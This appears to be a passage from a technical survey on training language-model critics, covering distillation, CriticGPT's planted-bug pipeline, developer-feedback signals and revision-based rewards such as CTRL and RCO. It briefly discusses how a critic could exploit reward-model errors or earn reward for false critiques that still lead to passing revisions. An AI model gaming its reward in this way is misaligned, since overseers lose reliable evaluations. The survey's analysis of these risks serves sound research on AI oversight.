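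SCRIT does use external supervision, although Tang and colleagues describe it as needing none. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a specialised model working with tools, computed the answer key, and a reward model selected which answers to use. When people checked 100 of the selected answers, about 85% were right, so some of the training critiques probably mark correct solutions as wrong because the answer key was wrong. The self-check also skews the data towards easy problems. It passed 92% of critiques on grade-school maths but only 27% on olympiad problems, where a critic presumably needs the most practice.

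### Can the student overtake its teacher?

Three of these projects allow a comparison after fine-tuning alone. All scores are F1 percentages, but the tests differ from row to row.

| Critic | Teacher | Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCritique | GPT-4 and three others | CriticBench | 24.7 | 75.2 | 78.8 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| DeepCritic | Qwen2.5-72B | Six sets of maths solutions | 34.1 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
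| SCRIT | The model itself, with reference solutions | PRM800K and ProcessBench | 37.8 | 45.0 | 37.8 (without references) |

DeepCritic's results varied by test set, which the average doesn't show. The student has a tenth of the teacher's parameters, yet it did better on competition problems from the MATH dataset (61.2% against 52.4%) and on PRM800K, the source of its training examples (48.0% against 45.3%). It did much worse on grade-school problems (59.2% against 72.2% on one set). The comparison also favours the student somewhat. The teacher took the test in a single pass, but it had written the training critiques in two, and DeepCritic used human labels to remove the failures.

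The same applies to SCRIT, where the model could see a solution when it wrote its training critiques. In both cases the student could overtake the teacher because the training data contained information that the teacher lacks at test time. MultiCritique's data contained little such information for open-ended tasks, and even after reinforcement learning its student scored far below GPT-4 Turbo on CriticEval (6.07 against 7.90). GPT-4's ratings of these critiques may have favoured its own style, so the true gap could be smaller.

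### What the student inherits

It is harder to establish whether students repeat their teachers' particular mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared two teachers in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, but they measured how well the students solved maths problems, not how well they wrote critiques. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1% after training on GPT-4o's critiques and 52.0% after training on those of the weaker GPT-4o mini, so the teacher's quality evidently matters. But both scores were above the 40.4% that the same model reached after training on answers that GPT-4o had judged correct. A student can therefore learn a good deal from critiques that are sometimes wrong.

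The student was not a reliable critic of its own work. When it criticised its solutions to MATH problems and retried those in which it found an error, its accuracy fell from 78.8% to 77.9% at the same sampling setting. On a problem about how many pairings four bowls and four glasses allow, it approved an answer of 1 and, in another attempt, rejected the right answer, 16. The researchers also found missed errors and false alarms in GPT-4o's critiques. But they did not test the student as a critic before training, so it may already have had these faults.

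Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on whether students learn judgement or only style. In *RefCritic*, they fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on about 10,000 critiques from a larger reasoning model, after removing those with wrong verdicts, formatting errors or leaked solutions. They tested the critics on answers to problems from AIME, an American maths competition. For Qwen2.5-14B, verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the generator revised its answers using these critiques, the share of problems it solved rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

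Even the rise in verdict accuracy may mean little. If the test kept the generator's natural mix of right and wrong answers, about 86% of them were wrong, and a critic that rejected every answer would have beaten the trained one. The second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, is a better test because it solved about half the problems at the first attempt. Its verdict accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, but its critiques did not become more useful for revision. After revision, it solved 52.1% of the problems with critiques from before the training and 51.4% with critiques from after it.

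Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached the right verdict through faulty or superficial reasoning. Many critiques located an error but gave vague advice or restated the problem. Qwen2.5-14B reached 21.2% with critiques from a version of the critic also trained with reinforcement learning, so the generator's limits don't fully explain the poor revisions.

Lan and colleagues saw a similar split when they fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter model on the older datasets. Auto-J's data raised the model's F1 score for verdicts from 24.7% to 67.8%, but GPT-4's rating of its critiques fell from 3.73 to 3.56. Prometheus's data doubled the verdict score and lowered the rating to 2.54, though here the model had to write the reference answer that Prometheus normally receives. UltraCM's data raised the verdict score to 58.7% and the rating to 4.42.

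Filtering probably explains part of this. Checking verdicts ensures that the last line of a critique is right, but the hundreds of words before it can still contain the teacher's mistakes. Fine-tuning then trains the student to reproduce all of it equally. Yang and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way to teach the format of a careful critique. To improve the critic further, they used reinforcement learning on verdicts, which raised DeepCritic's average from 54.1% to 67.1%, above its teacher's 54.6%.

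## How does training on human ratings of critiques work?

Human raters compare several of a critic's own attempts, which gives it feedback that imitation lacks. They can also recognise good objections that they would never have thought of. But a rater who can't tell whether an objection is true may reward it for sounding convincing. To reduce this risk, McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in most of the code that CriticGPT learned to review.

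### From a planted bug to a trained critic

The code came from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues selected replies that were at least half Python, kept the largest block of code in each and discarded the rest. The main pipeline then had five steps:

1. A contractor edits the code to plant a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks the bug against an existing critic, which should miss it in at least one of three attempts. If the bug is too easy, the contractor plants a trickier one.
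3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the edited code: three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. They rate each critique's features and rank the four by overall quality.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The researchers did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for them and the critics to find. They also replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project. Much of the data therefore contains bugs that ChatGPT tended to miss, and much contains bugs that an early CriticGPT tended to miss.

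Contractors didn't see who or what had written each critique, though they could presumably recognise their own words. They rated their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, but occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful or more complete than their own. They justified each rating in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a random sample.

The fourth step turns rankings into a number that reinforcement learning can use. The pipeline resembles ChatGPT's, and in OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work the reward model gave each output a score r and treated the difference between two scores as a prediction:

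P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the running example of the faulty `n_lists` function, if the reward model gives the critique about the shared list a score of 2.0 and the one about the undescriptive name 0.5, it predicts about an 82% chance that a rater prefers the first. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed preferences more probable. A ranking of four critiques provides six such pairs. CriticGPT's reward model was trained on all the critique comparisons and as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the compute budget allowed.

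The dataset was fairly small. Its token counts imply about 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 unmodified ones, with roughly 22,000 and 23,000 model-written critiques respectively. (McAleese and colleagues say that the large majority of the training data had planted bugs, which doesn't fit these counts unless they weighted the two parts differently.)

In one published sample of CriticGPT's critiques, a user wants a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's code checks whether the path starts with that text. CriticGPT writes that an attacker could get around the check with a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir2`, or with a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. Both attacks work, but the function CriticGPT recommends, `os.path.commonpath`, only compares the text of paths, so on its own it stops only the first. CriticGPT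 also warns that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstates the severity of such issues.

### Why plant the bug?

When contractors rate critiques of an answer with a planted bug, they know at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Many unmodified answers contain no serious bug, so a critic has little to find. If an unmodified answer does contain one, contractors may not notice that a critique missed it. They may also be unable to check an obscure claim, and style influences their preferences.

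Raters who had a bug description agreed with each other more, which supports this reasoning. Raters also agreed much more about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a flaw. Agreement matters because a reward model can't learn much from preferences that change with the rater.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons from unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, probably because the noisier preferences produced a worse reward model. This evidence is weaker than the main results because GPT-4 did the scoring instead of people. Leaving out the planted bugs also removes more than half of the answers, and the paper does not describe a control with the same amount of data, so part of the decline could come from the smaller dataset.

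Planted bugs could leave traces, such as a line in a slightly different style, and a critic could learn to look for those instead of bugs. To test this, the researchers trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. The task was hard for small models, and accuracy improved steadily with size, which suggests that the edits left no easily detected traces.

The classifiers also give some evidence about the gap between discrimination and critique that Saunders and colleagues measured. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. So a critic can name flaws that a classifier misses, at least when the classifier only learns to output one number. McAleese and colleagues concluded that classifiers were not a good way to find out what a model knows, and left the gap to future work.

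### What did CriticGPT achieve?

On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human critics came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the human critics did. The researchers attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The researchers expect that some people could outperform the models.

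On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. Both rates round to 63%, the best-known result, so accounts that apply it to different comparisons are all correct. The paper's abstract and SiliconANGLE (2024) report the preference over humans. OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), and The Decoder report the preference over ChatGPT.

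The paper's 69% confidence intervals for these rates are 60.5–65.1% and 59.6–65.8%. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, though still above 50%. The "naturally occurring" bugs were ones in ChatGPT's code that an earlier rater had noticed and described, so the test leaves out natural bugs that people overlook.

The headline rates also reflect Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates many critiques and uses the reward model to help choose one. To measure the effect of training alone, McAleese and colleagues compared critics of different sizes without this search. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and so did models trained as critics. They extrapolated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

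The researchers call this estimate naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT, which reported more problems and had received more training. In a fairer comparison, with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar budget, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer spurious complaints, so its training on planted bugs carried over to natural ones.

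### Answers that people had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

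The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, while the 6% applies to supposedly flawless answers in general. If CriticGPT had flagged one answer in four, for example, the downgraded answers would be 6% of the total, no more than second raters found on their own, though raters would not have had to review the other three-quarters. Wrong critiques may also have persuaded some raters to lower their ratings. The experiment shows that a critic trained on code can direct people to problems in other subjects, but not that critiques quadruple the number of errors people find.

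In the one setting where tests determined which answer was right, critiques from an early critic made no significant difference to how well contractors judged the answers. The researchers collected passing and failing solutions to hard programming problems and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the passing one without running the code. The researchers suspect the critiques didn't help because finding a passing solution had taken many attempts, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. Contractors can evidently prefer a model's critiques without getting better at judging the answers.

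### How far do planted bugs resemble real ones?

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" lists several other limits. The code was short. Answers with planted bugs averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% had no more than 660. The researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines or files. Nitpicks and invented flaws became less common but were still frequent. The researchers also never tested whether a generator improves when its raters have CriticGPT's help, which was the purpose of the project. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but noted that a critic could also introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

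The limitation most specific to this method is that planted bugs differ from natural ones. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. This is partly because the researchers used only natural bugs that someone had already caught. During training, CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

The running example suggests how this could happen. The function `reverse_list` already failed to reverse its list before the contractor's edit, so a critique that mentions only this problem gets no credit for including the known bug. It could still get credit for comprehensiveness, but only if the contractor notices the problem too. Knowing one flaw makes ratings more reliable, but it may also draw the contractor's attention away from others.

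McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs, because those bugs might be closer to the mistakes models usually make. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, did this for maths with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step of a solution to contain an error. The other, the critic, writes a short analysis of the step and decides whether it is correct.

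Another model, not a person, checks that the new step is wrong by finishing the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair counts only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and all the attempts from the altered step fail. The critic receives a reward of +1 for catching the error and −1 for missing it. The sneaky generator receives the opposite reward, and it is also penalized if its change does no harm. The critic's training data includes correct steps as well, so the critic would not gain by rejecting everything.

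During training, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K, two sets of maths solutions with human labels. The critic and the sneaky generator had to be fairly evenly matched for their contest to be useful. The first generator was too weak, so Chen and colleagues ran an improved version against the original critic to produce the second round of training data.

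This result contrasts with the decline that Tang and colleagues saw in SCRIT when a model planted the errors. SCRIT had no opponent to push that model towards harder errors, which may explain the difference. But Chen and colleagues' reward depends on the verdict about a step, and their pipeline, unlike CriticGPT's, has no written description of the error. A critic that rejects the faulty step for a wrong reason earns the same +1 as one that gives the right reason.

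*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) gives a reason for caution about artificial errors. It trains one model both to plant bugs and to fix them. A planted bug counts if the program still runs but fails at least one test. A failed test shows that the bug is real, but not that a programmer or a model would make it, so the planted bugs can become unrealistic. To prevent this, the method anchors them to a collection of reference bugs.

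*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and sudoku. One in five worked solutions contained up to four artificial errors, each followed by an exclamation and a correction. The models did not learn to correct themselves, and more elaborate ways of choosing where to put the errors did not help. These were very small models checking their own work, so the result is weak evidence about how a large critic would review someone else's. CriticGPT, which trained on planted bugs, also learned to catch natural ones. That is better evidence than either project that planting errors can work, at least when people create the bugs carefully.

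### Can developers' actions replace ratings?

Once a critic is in use, people's responses to its critiques during their work can serve as ratings. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later code reviewer at OpenAI. They say that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice." The newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, and developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of its comments.

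Some systems collect explicit feedback. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes a tool that lets developers give a review comment a thumbs up or down and explain why. A language model grades each explanation from 0 to 5 and rewrites it as a one-sentence critique of the comment. These critiques help train a model that judges reviews. But most developers who ignore a comment won't explain why.

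Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, judge code review suggestions by what developers fix afterwards. Their dataset covers over 500,000 public GitHub pull requests reviewed by 18 AI tools. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase that others can review before it is added. GPT-5 Nano reads each one in three steps: it lists the tool's suggestions, lists the problems that the developer fixed afterwards, and matches the two lists. A suggestion counts as useful if it matches a fix. Precision is the share of suggestions with a match, and recall is the share of fixed problems that the tool had pointed out.

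More than half of the pull requests have no human activity after the review, so it is impossible to tell whether the developer rejected the suggestions or never read them. The default filters remove these pull requests and those opened by bots, and limit how many can come from the same developer and codebase. About 41% of the pull requests remain after filtering.

To test whether a critic can learn from this signal, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in two stages. They first trained it to imitate suggestions that developers had acted on, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. Each pair contained an accepted and an ignored suggestion by the same tool on the same pull request. The two were similar in length, so the model couldn't simply learn to prefer longer or shorter comments. As a control, they trained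 another model on the same pairs with the accepted and ignored labels swapped.

They ran the experiment twice, once with whole pull requests and once with only the commented passage and the lines around it. The table gives F1 scores as percentages on 60 pull requests from codebases the model had not seen.

| Training | Whole pull request | Commented passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 52.6 |
| Imitation only | 56.2 | 41.3 |
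| Imitation, then real preferences | 56.3 | 49.5 |
| Imitation, then swapped preferences | 50.2 | 40.9 |

Training on real preferences beat training on swapped ones by 6.1 points on whole pull requests and 8.6 on passages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers' responses contain something a model can learn. But the practical benefit looks smaller in the rest of the table. On whole pull requests, real preferences added only 0.1 points to imitation, and nearly all of the gap comes from the harm done by swapping them. On passages, real preferences recovered most of what imitation had lost, but the model still scored below its starting point.

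All of these differences could be noise. On whole pull requests, the 95% intervals overlap, running from 48 to 66 for real preferences and from 40 to 61 for swapped preferences. The researchers trained each model only once, and the number of parameters they updated was equal to 0.03% of the model's total. They also planned a control with random preferences but had not yet run it. They describe the experiment as a minimal probe. The main reason to take the gap seriously is that it appeared in both versions.

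F1 here measures agreement with developers' actions, the same proxy used in training, so a higher score may not mean that the critic finds more real flaws. A developer may agree with a suggestion but put off the work, or fix the problem in a later pull request, and both cases count against the critic. A bug that neither the tool nor the developer notices doesn't affect the score. Renaming `n_lists` takes seconds, while addressing a sound objection to the design of a whole program could take weeks, so a critic that learns from developers' actions may come to favour requests that are quick to carry out.

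Zhang and colleagues had experts assess 150 comments to test whether developers' actions reflect comment quality. The researchers counted 91 of the comments (60.7%) as identifying real issues, and tools with more accurate comments also tended to have higher precision (a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools). But the experts could see the developers' later changes. They had also called 55 of the 91 comments only partly accurate, and the researchers counted these as real because a later change had fixed the issue. The assessment therefore depended partly on the developers' actions it was meant to check. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

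Developers respond only after a review is finished, which is too late for reinforcement learning that needs a reward for each output during training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to predict the response. This model would be another reward model, and a critic could exploit its errors, as it can with a reward model trained on contractors' rankings.

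## Can a critique be rewarded by the revision it leads to?

Trainers can reward a critic by giving its critique to the generator, the language model that wrote the answer, and using the score of the revised answer as the critic's reward. They keep the generator fixed during this training. The generator can revise its answer as soon as it receives a critique, which is fast enough for reinforcement learning, whereas developers may take days to respond to a review comment.

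If a critique is rewarded by the revision it leads to, nobody has to judge the critique itself, which people seem to find harder than judging an answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had three doctoral students compare pairs of critiques and the revisions they led to. Any two students agreed on 58.5–63% of the critique comparisons and 73.5–79.5% of the revision comparisons.

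### The objective

Xie and colleagues call their method CTRL, for Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning. It trains a critic of solutions to programming problems, and its objective is:

J(θ) = E[R(y)], with c drawn from Q_θ(c | x, y′) and y drawn from π(y | x, y′, c)

- x is the problem, and y′ is the generator's first solution.
- Q_θ is the critic, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
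- c is the critique that the critic writes after reading x and y′.
- π is the generator. It writes both y′ and the revision y, and training doesn't change it.
- R(y) is 1 if the revision passes all the unit tests for the problem and 0 if it doesn't.
- E is the average over problems, first solutions, critiques and revisions.

J(θ) is therefore the share of revisions that pass. The formula has no term for whether the critique is true. In the running example, a critic might falsely claim that `n_lists` crashes when n is zero. If the generator then rewrites the function with a loop that happens to build separate lists, the false critique gets the full reward.

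### Two earlier versions

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained a critic with 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, which is more than 200 times as large and whose parameters they could not change. They first fine-tuned the critic on example critiques and then used PPO. For summaries and plans for everyday tasks, the reward was ROUGE, a measure of word overlap between GPT-3's revision and a reference answer. For a third task, putting words in alphabetical order, it was:

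reward = 1 − (word edits needed to correct the list / length of the longer list)

If the words are "mug, greek, book, house" and the revision is "book, greek, house", one insertion would correct it, so the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at the first attempt. After critiques from the fine-tuned critic, this fell to 38.9%, probably because the example critiques described artificial errors that GPT-3 rarely made. Training the critic with reinforcement learning raised the score to 66.1%. But GPT-3 also reached 65.9%, only two fewer lists out of the 1,000 in the test set, when the researchers replaced every critique with the words "Improve the answer." Correct critiques raised the score to 75.9%, so better critiques could have helped GPT-3. The critic had a clearer advantage over the fixed instruction on the planning task, where the main ROUGE score was 22.1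 against 15.8.

Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, applied the idea to agents, which are language models that act in several steps, such as searching Wikipedia to answer a question. When an attempt fails, a 7-billion-parameter critic writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the agent reads it before trying again. The critic's reward is the next attempt's score minus the failed attempt's score. The researchers set the agent's sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so that a change in score would mostly come from the reflection.

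One question asks for a Teen Titans spin-off series, and the agent named both the original series and the spin-off. An untrained model's reflection repeated the steps that had failed, while the trained critic's reflection directed the agent to the word "spinoff". With GPT-3 as the agent and four retries, using the trained critic's reflections instead of an untrained model's raised success from 50% to 54% on 100 Wikipedia questions and from 84% to 100% on simulated household tasks, but only from 35% to 36% on an online shopping task. This critic has an easier job than most, because it is given the attempt's score and only has to explain the failure.

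### How CTRL prepares the critic

CTRL starts with a critic that can't do much. Qwen2.5-Coder, the 32-billion-parameter model that serves as the generator and as the starting point for the critic, gained only about half a point on CodeContests from criticising its own work. But when Xie and colleagues showed it the results of running the tests, its critiques raised the score from 7.88% to 11.76%. Giving the raw test results to the generator without a critique raised it only to 8.97%. The model could evidently explain a failure once it knew about it, so the first stage of training uses test results to produce example critiques:

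1. The generator writes a solution to each of 18,820 training problems, and a program runs the tests.
2. A template turns the result into a hint. If some tests fail, the hint gives an input with the expected and actual outputs. If the program crashes, it gives the error and the code responsible. If every test fails, it recommends asking for a fresh start, and if every test passes, it recommends brief praise.
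3. The model writes a critique with the hint in view. The prompt tells it not to mention the hint or give a direct solution, and the researchers discard critiques that mention the hint anyway.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on these critiques but leave the hints out of the input.

The critic thus learns to write critiques from the code alone that it could previously write only with the test results. In the second stage, it writes its own critiques without hints, and GRPO rewards those that lead to a passing revision.

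### Why the reward is noisy

The critic's reward depends on two random samples, the critique and the revision the generator writes in response. Suppose one critique leads to a passing revision 30% of the time and another only 10% of the time. If the generator writes one revision for each, the better critique gets the higher reward in 27% of cases (0.3 × 0.9), the worse one does in 7% (0.1 × 0.7), and they tie in the remaining 66%. It takes many such comparisons to detect the better critique, so each training update is a noisy estimate of the direction that would improve the critic.

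GRPO compares critiques of the same solution, so differences in difficulty between problems don't add noise, but the generator still does. In the earlier example of four critiques of `n_lists`, only the first led to a working revision, and the other three each got an advantage of −0.58. Training makes all three less probable, even if one of them described the bug correctly and the generator failed to fix it.

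On hard problems, it is common for every revision in a group to fail, which gives the critic no training signal. CTRL samples eight critiques per solution, and if each has a 10% chance of leading to a successful revision, all eight fail 43% of the time. Sampling more critiques makes this less likely, and sampling several revisions per critique makes each reward more reliable, but both require more computation.

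### What CTRL achieved

The table shows results on CodeContests with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. All figures are percentages of all solutions.

| Feedback before the revision | Solved | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained critic with test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Critic after fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
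| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| The same critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning alone made no difference to the final score. The fine-tuned critic helped the generator fix more solutions than the untrained critic did, but it also led the generator to break 38% of the correct ones (3.03 out of 7.88). Reinforcement learning lowered this to 11% and increased the number of fixes. The resulting critic did as well without the test results as the untrained critic did with them.

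Five rounds of critique and revision doubled the original score, taking it well above the 12.48% that the generator reached after five rounds of critiques from GPT-4o. However, some of the gain may have little to do with the critic's advice. The process stops when the critic's verdict is "correct", so a critic that merely prompted fresh attempts and recognised a good one would also raise the score. The revisions were indeed quite unlike the originals, with an average similarity of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for the untrained critic. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the critic recommends major changes where they are needed. They don't report a comparison with revisions written without feedback, which would help to separate the two explanations.

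The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator it was not trained with. On CodeContests, it raised GPT-4o's score from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and 25.45% after five, while five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques left the score at 20.61%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, one round with the trained critic raised the score from 32.32% to 33.39%, but the untrained version raised it to 35.36%. Averaged over three benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 44.75% with the trained critic and 44.09% with the untrained one, so the benefit for a new generator was small outside CodeContests.

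Revised programs also ran out of time more often. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of Qwen2.5-Coder's solutions timed out after a critique from the trained critic, compared with 10.54% of its first attempts. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions, but one of their sample critiques suggests a less favorable explanation. The problem in that sample is to count the parts of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The solution counts each kind separately and adds the totals, so it double-counts any part that meets both conditions.

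The critique mentions the overlap but also falsely claims that the code skips parts of the string. It then recommends nested loops that go through the parts one by one. This would give the right answer but take much longer on long strings, and a small change to the original method would also have worked. Because the reward depends only on whether the revision passes, this kind of advice can receive the same reward as an accurate diagnosis if the program finishes in time.

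### Replacing the tests with preferences

Most writing has no unit tests. Yu and colleagues replaced them with a judge that compares each revision with the first answer, in a method called Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). They define the utility of a critique as the probability that the judge prefers a revision based on it:

CU(c) = P(revision preferred to first answer, given critique c)

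To estimate a critique's utility, the generator writes five revisions using that critique. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the first answer in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the ten comparisons give six wins, two ties and two losses, the utility is (6 + 1) / 10 = 0.7. Using several revisions makes the estimate less noisy than CTRL's, which uses only one.

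The researchers collected four critiques of each answer in advance instead of sampling new ones during training. They then trained the critic to shift its probabilities towards a target:

target probability of c ∝ original probability of c × exp(CU(c) / β)

The parameter β, set to 0.1, determines how far the critic may move from its starting point, much like the KL penalty in PPO. If two critiques start out equally probable and have utilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the target makes the first e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as the second.

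The table gives average utilities, multiplied by 100, for a critic based on Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 was the judge, and the generators were five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. "Direct preferences" refers to a critic trained on Qwen's choice between two critiques, without any revisions.

| Task | No critique | Untrained critic | Direct preferences | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 75.2 | 75.8 | 68.7 | 87.0 |
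| Summarization | 77.6 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| Question answering | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 94.2 |
| Maths | 64.5 | 69.8 | 63.8 | 76.2 |
| Code | 65.8 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 78.3 |
| Overall | 72.6 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |

RCO improved results on all five tasks, while training this critic on direct preferences made it slightly worse overall. The doctoral students' comparisons suggest why. They preferred RCO's critiques in 38% of comparisons and those of the critic trained on direct preferences in 29.5%, but the gap was wider for the resulting revisions (47.5% against 27%). The critic trained on direct preferences tended to write thorough analyses with vague or impractical advice. In one case, it recommended citing academic studies, and the generator hallucinated in response.

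A judge's preference doesn't always match correctness. On maths, the trained 8-billion-parameter critic and an untrained Llama 3 70B critic had the same utility, 76.2. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, the generators reached 71.0% with the trained critic and 76.1% with the 70B critic. The trained critic still did far better than its untrained version, which led to 58.1%.

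### Did the critique cause the improvement?

A revision depends on the generator as well as the critique, so the critic can earn reward for the generator's work or lose it because of the generator's failures. In the running example, a weak generator might read a good critique of the shared list and change the code to `[[].copy()] * n`, which still repeats a single list, so the critique earns no reward. A strong generator might notice the bug on any second look and fix it even if the critique only complained about the function's name, and that critique would be rewarded.

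An early experiment by Xie and colleagues hints at the first problem. Before any training, they paired critics and generators of different sizes and let the critics see the test results. With critiques from the 32-billion-parameter model, a generator of the same size solved 50% more problems, but the 7-billion-parameter generator solved 11% fewer. For each generator, the percentages are all multiples of one fraction (a ninth, an eleventh or a tenth), so they are probably based on only about ten solved problems per generator.

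*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tests this more carefully on 1,000 writing tasks. A larger generator given the same critiques followed them more closely and improved its answers more. When the researchers kept the same generator but used a larger critic, a judge rated the critiques more highly, but the revisions were hardly better on average.

In several experiments, the generator also revises its answer without a real critique, a comparison that CTRL lacks. The last column shows how much of the improvement the generator achieved this way.

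| Test | First answer | No real critique | Trained critic | Share of gain without a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical lists (Akyürek and colleagues) | 63.7 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 92% |
| GSM8K (Yu and colleagues) | 42.1 | 54.4 | 71.0 | 43% |
| WritingBench (*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*) | 72.3 | 73.3 | 75.1 | 35% |
| MBPP, short programs (Yu and colleagues) | 35.8 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 26% |

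The writing experiment, from August 2026, includes two further controls. A generic critique raised the score by 1.01 points, about the same as revising without a critique (0.97). A critique of a different text raised it by 0.55, while a critique of the text itself raised it by 2.78. The trained critic therefore helped through the content of its critiques, not only by prompting a second attempt.

Trained critics help strong generators less than weak ones. In Yu and colleagues' tests, revisions by Llama 3 70B had an average preference score of 87.5 without a critique. Critiques from the five untrained critics lowered this to between 71.4 and 82.9, while critiques from the same critics after RCO training raised it to between 89.1 and 93.6. The critics apparently learned, in large part, not to mislead a capable generator. For Llama 2 7B, the weakest generator, the score was 58.7 without a critique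 and between 68.0 and 82.6 with a trained critic.

GRPO already corrects part of the credit problem. All the critiques in a group go to the same generator with the same first answer, so any improvement the generator would make without help raises every reward equally on average, and subtracting the group mean removes this shared gain. But the rewards are still noisy, and the subtraction doesn't distinguish a false critique that leads to a successful rewrite from a true one that does the same.

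Some newer methods change the reward. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for sarcasm detection, treats feedback as neutral if the revision shows no improvement, so that the critic doesn't learn to give generic or unnecessary advice. It adds a separate reward for scoring the first answer correctly. *ReCrit* (2026) gives the largest reward for correcting a wrong answer and the largest penalty for spoiling a right one. It gives a smaller reward for keeping a right answer, and only a weak penalty when a wrong answer stays wrong, because the model may lack the ability to solve the problem.

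Such weights would make no difference in CTRL. All critiques in a group concern the same first solution, so only two of the four outcomes are possible, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between their rewards. For example, rewards of 2, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. The weights can matter only if trainers compare outputs across different first solutions or scale the rewards in another way.

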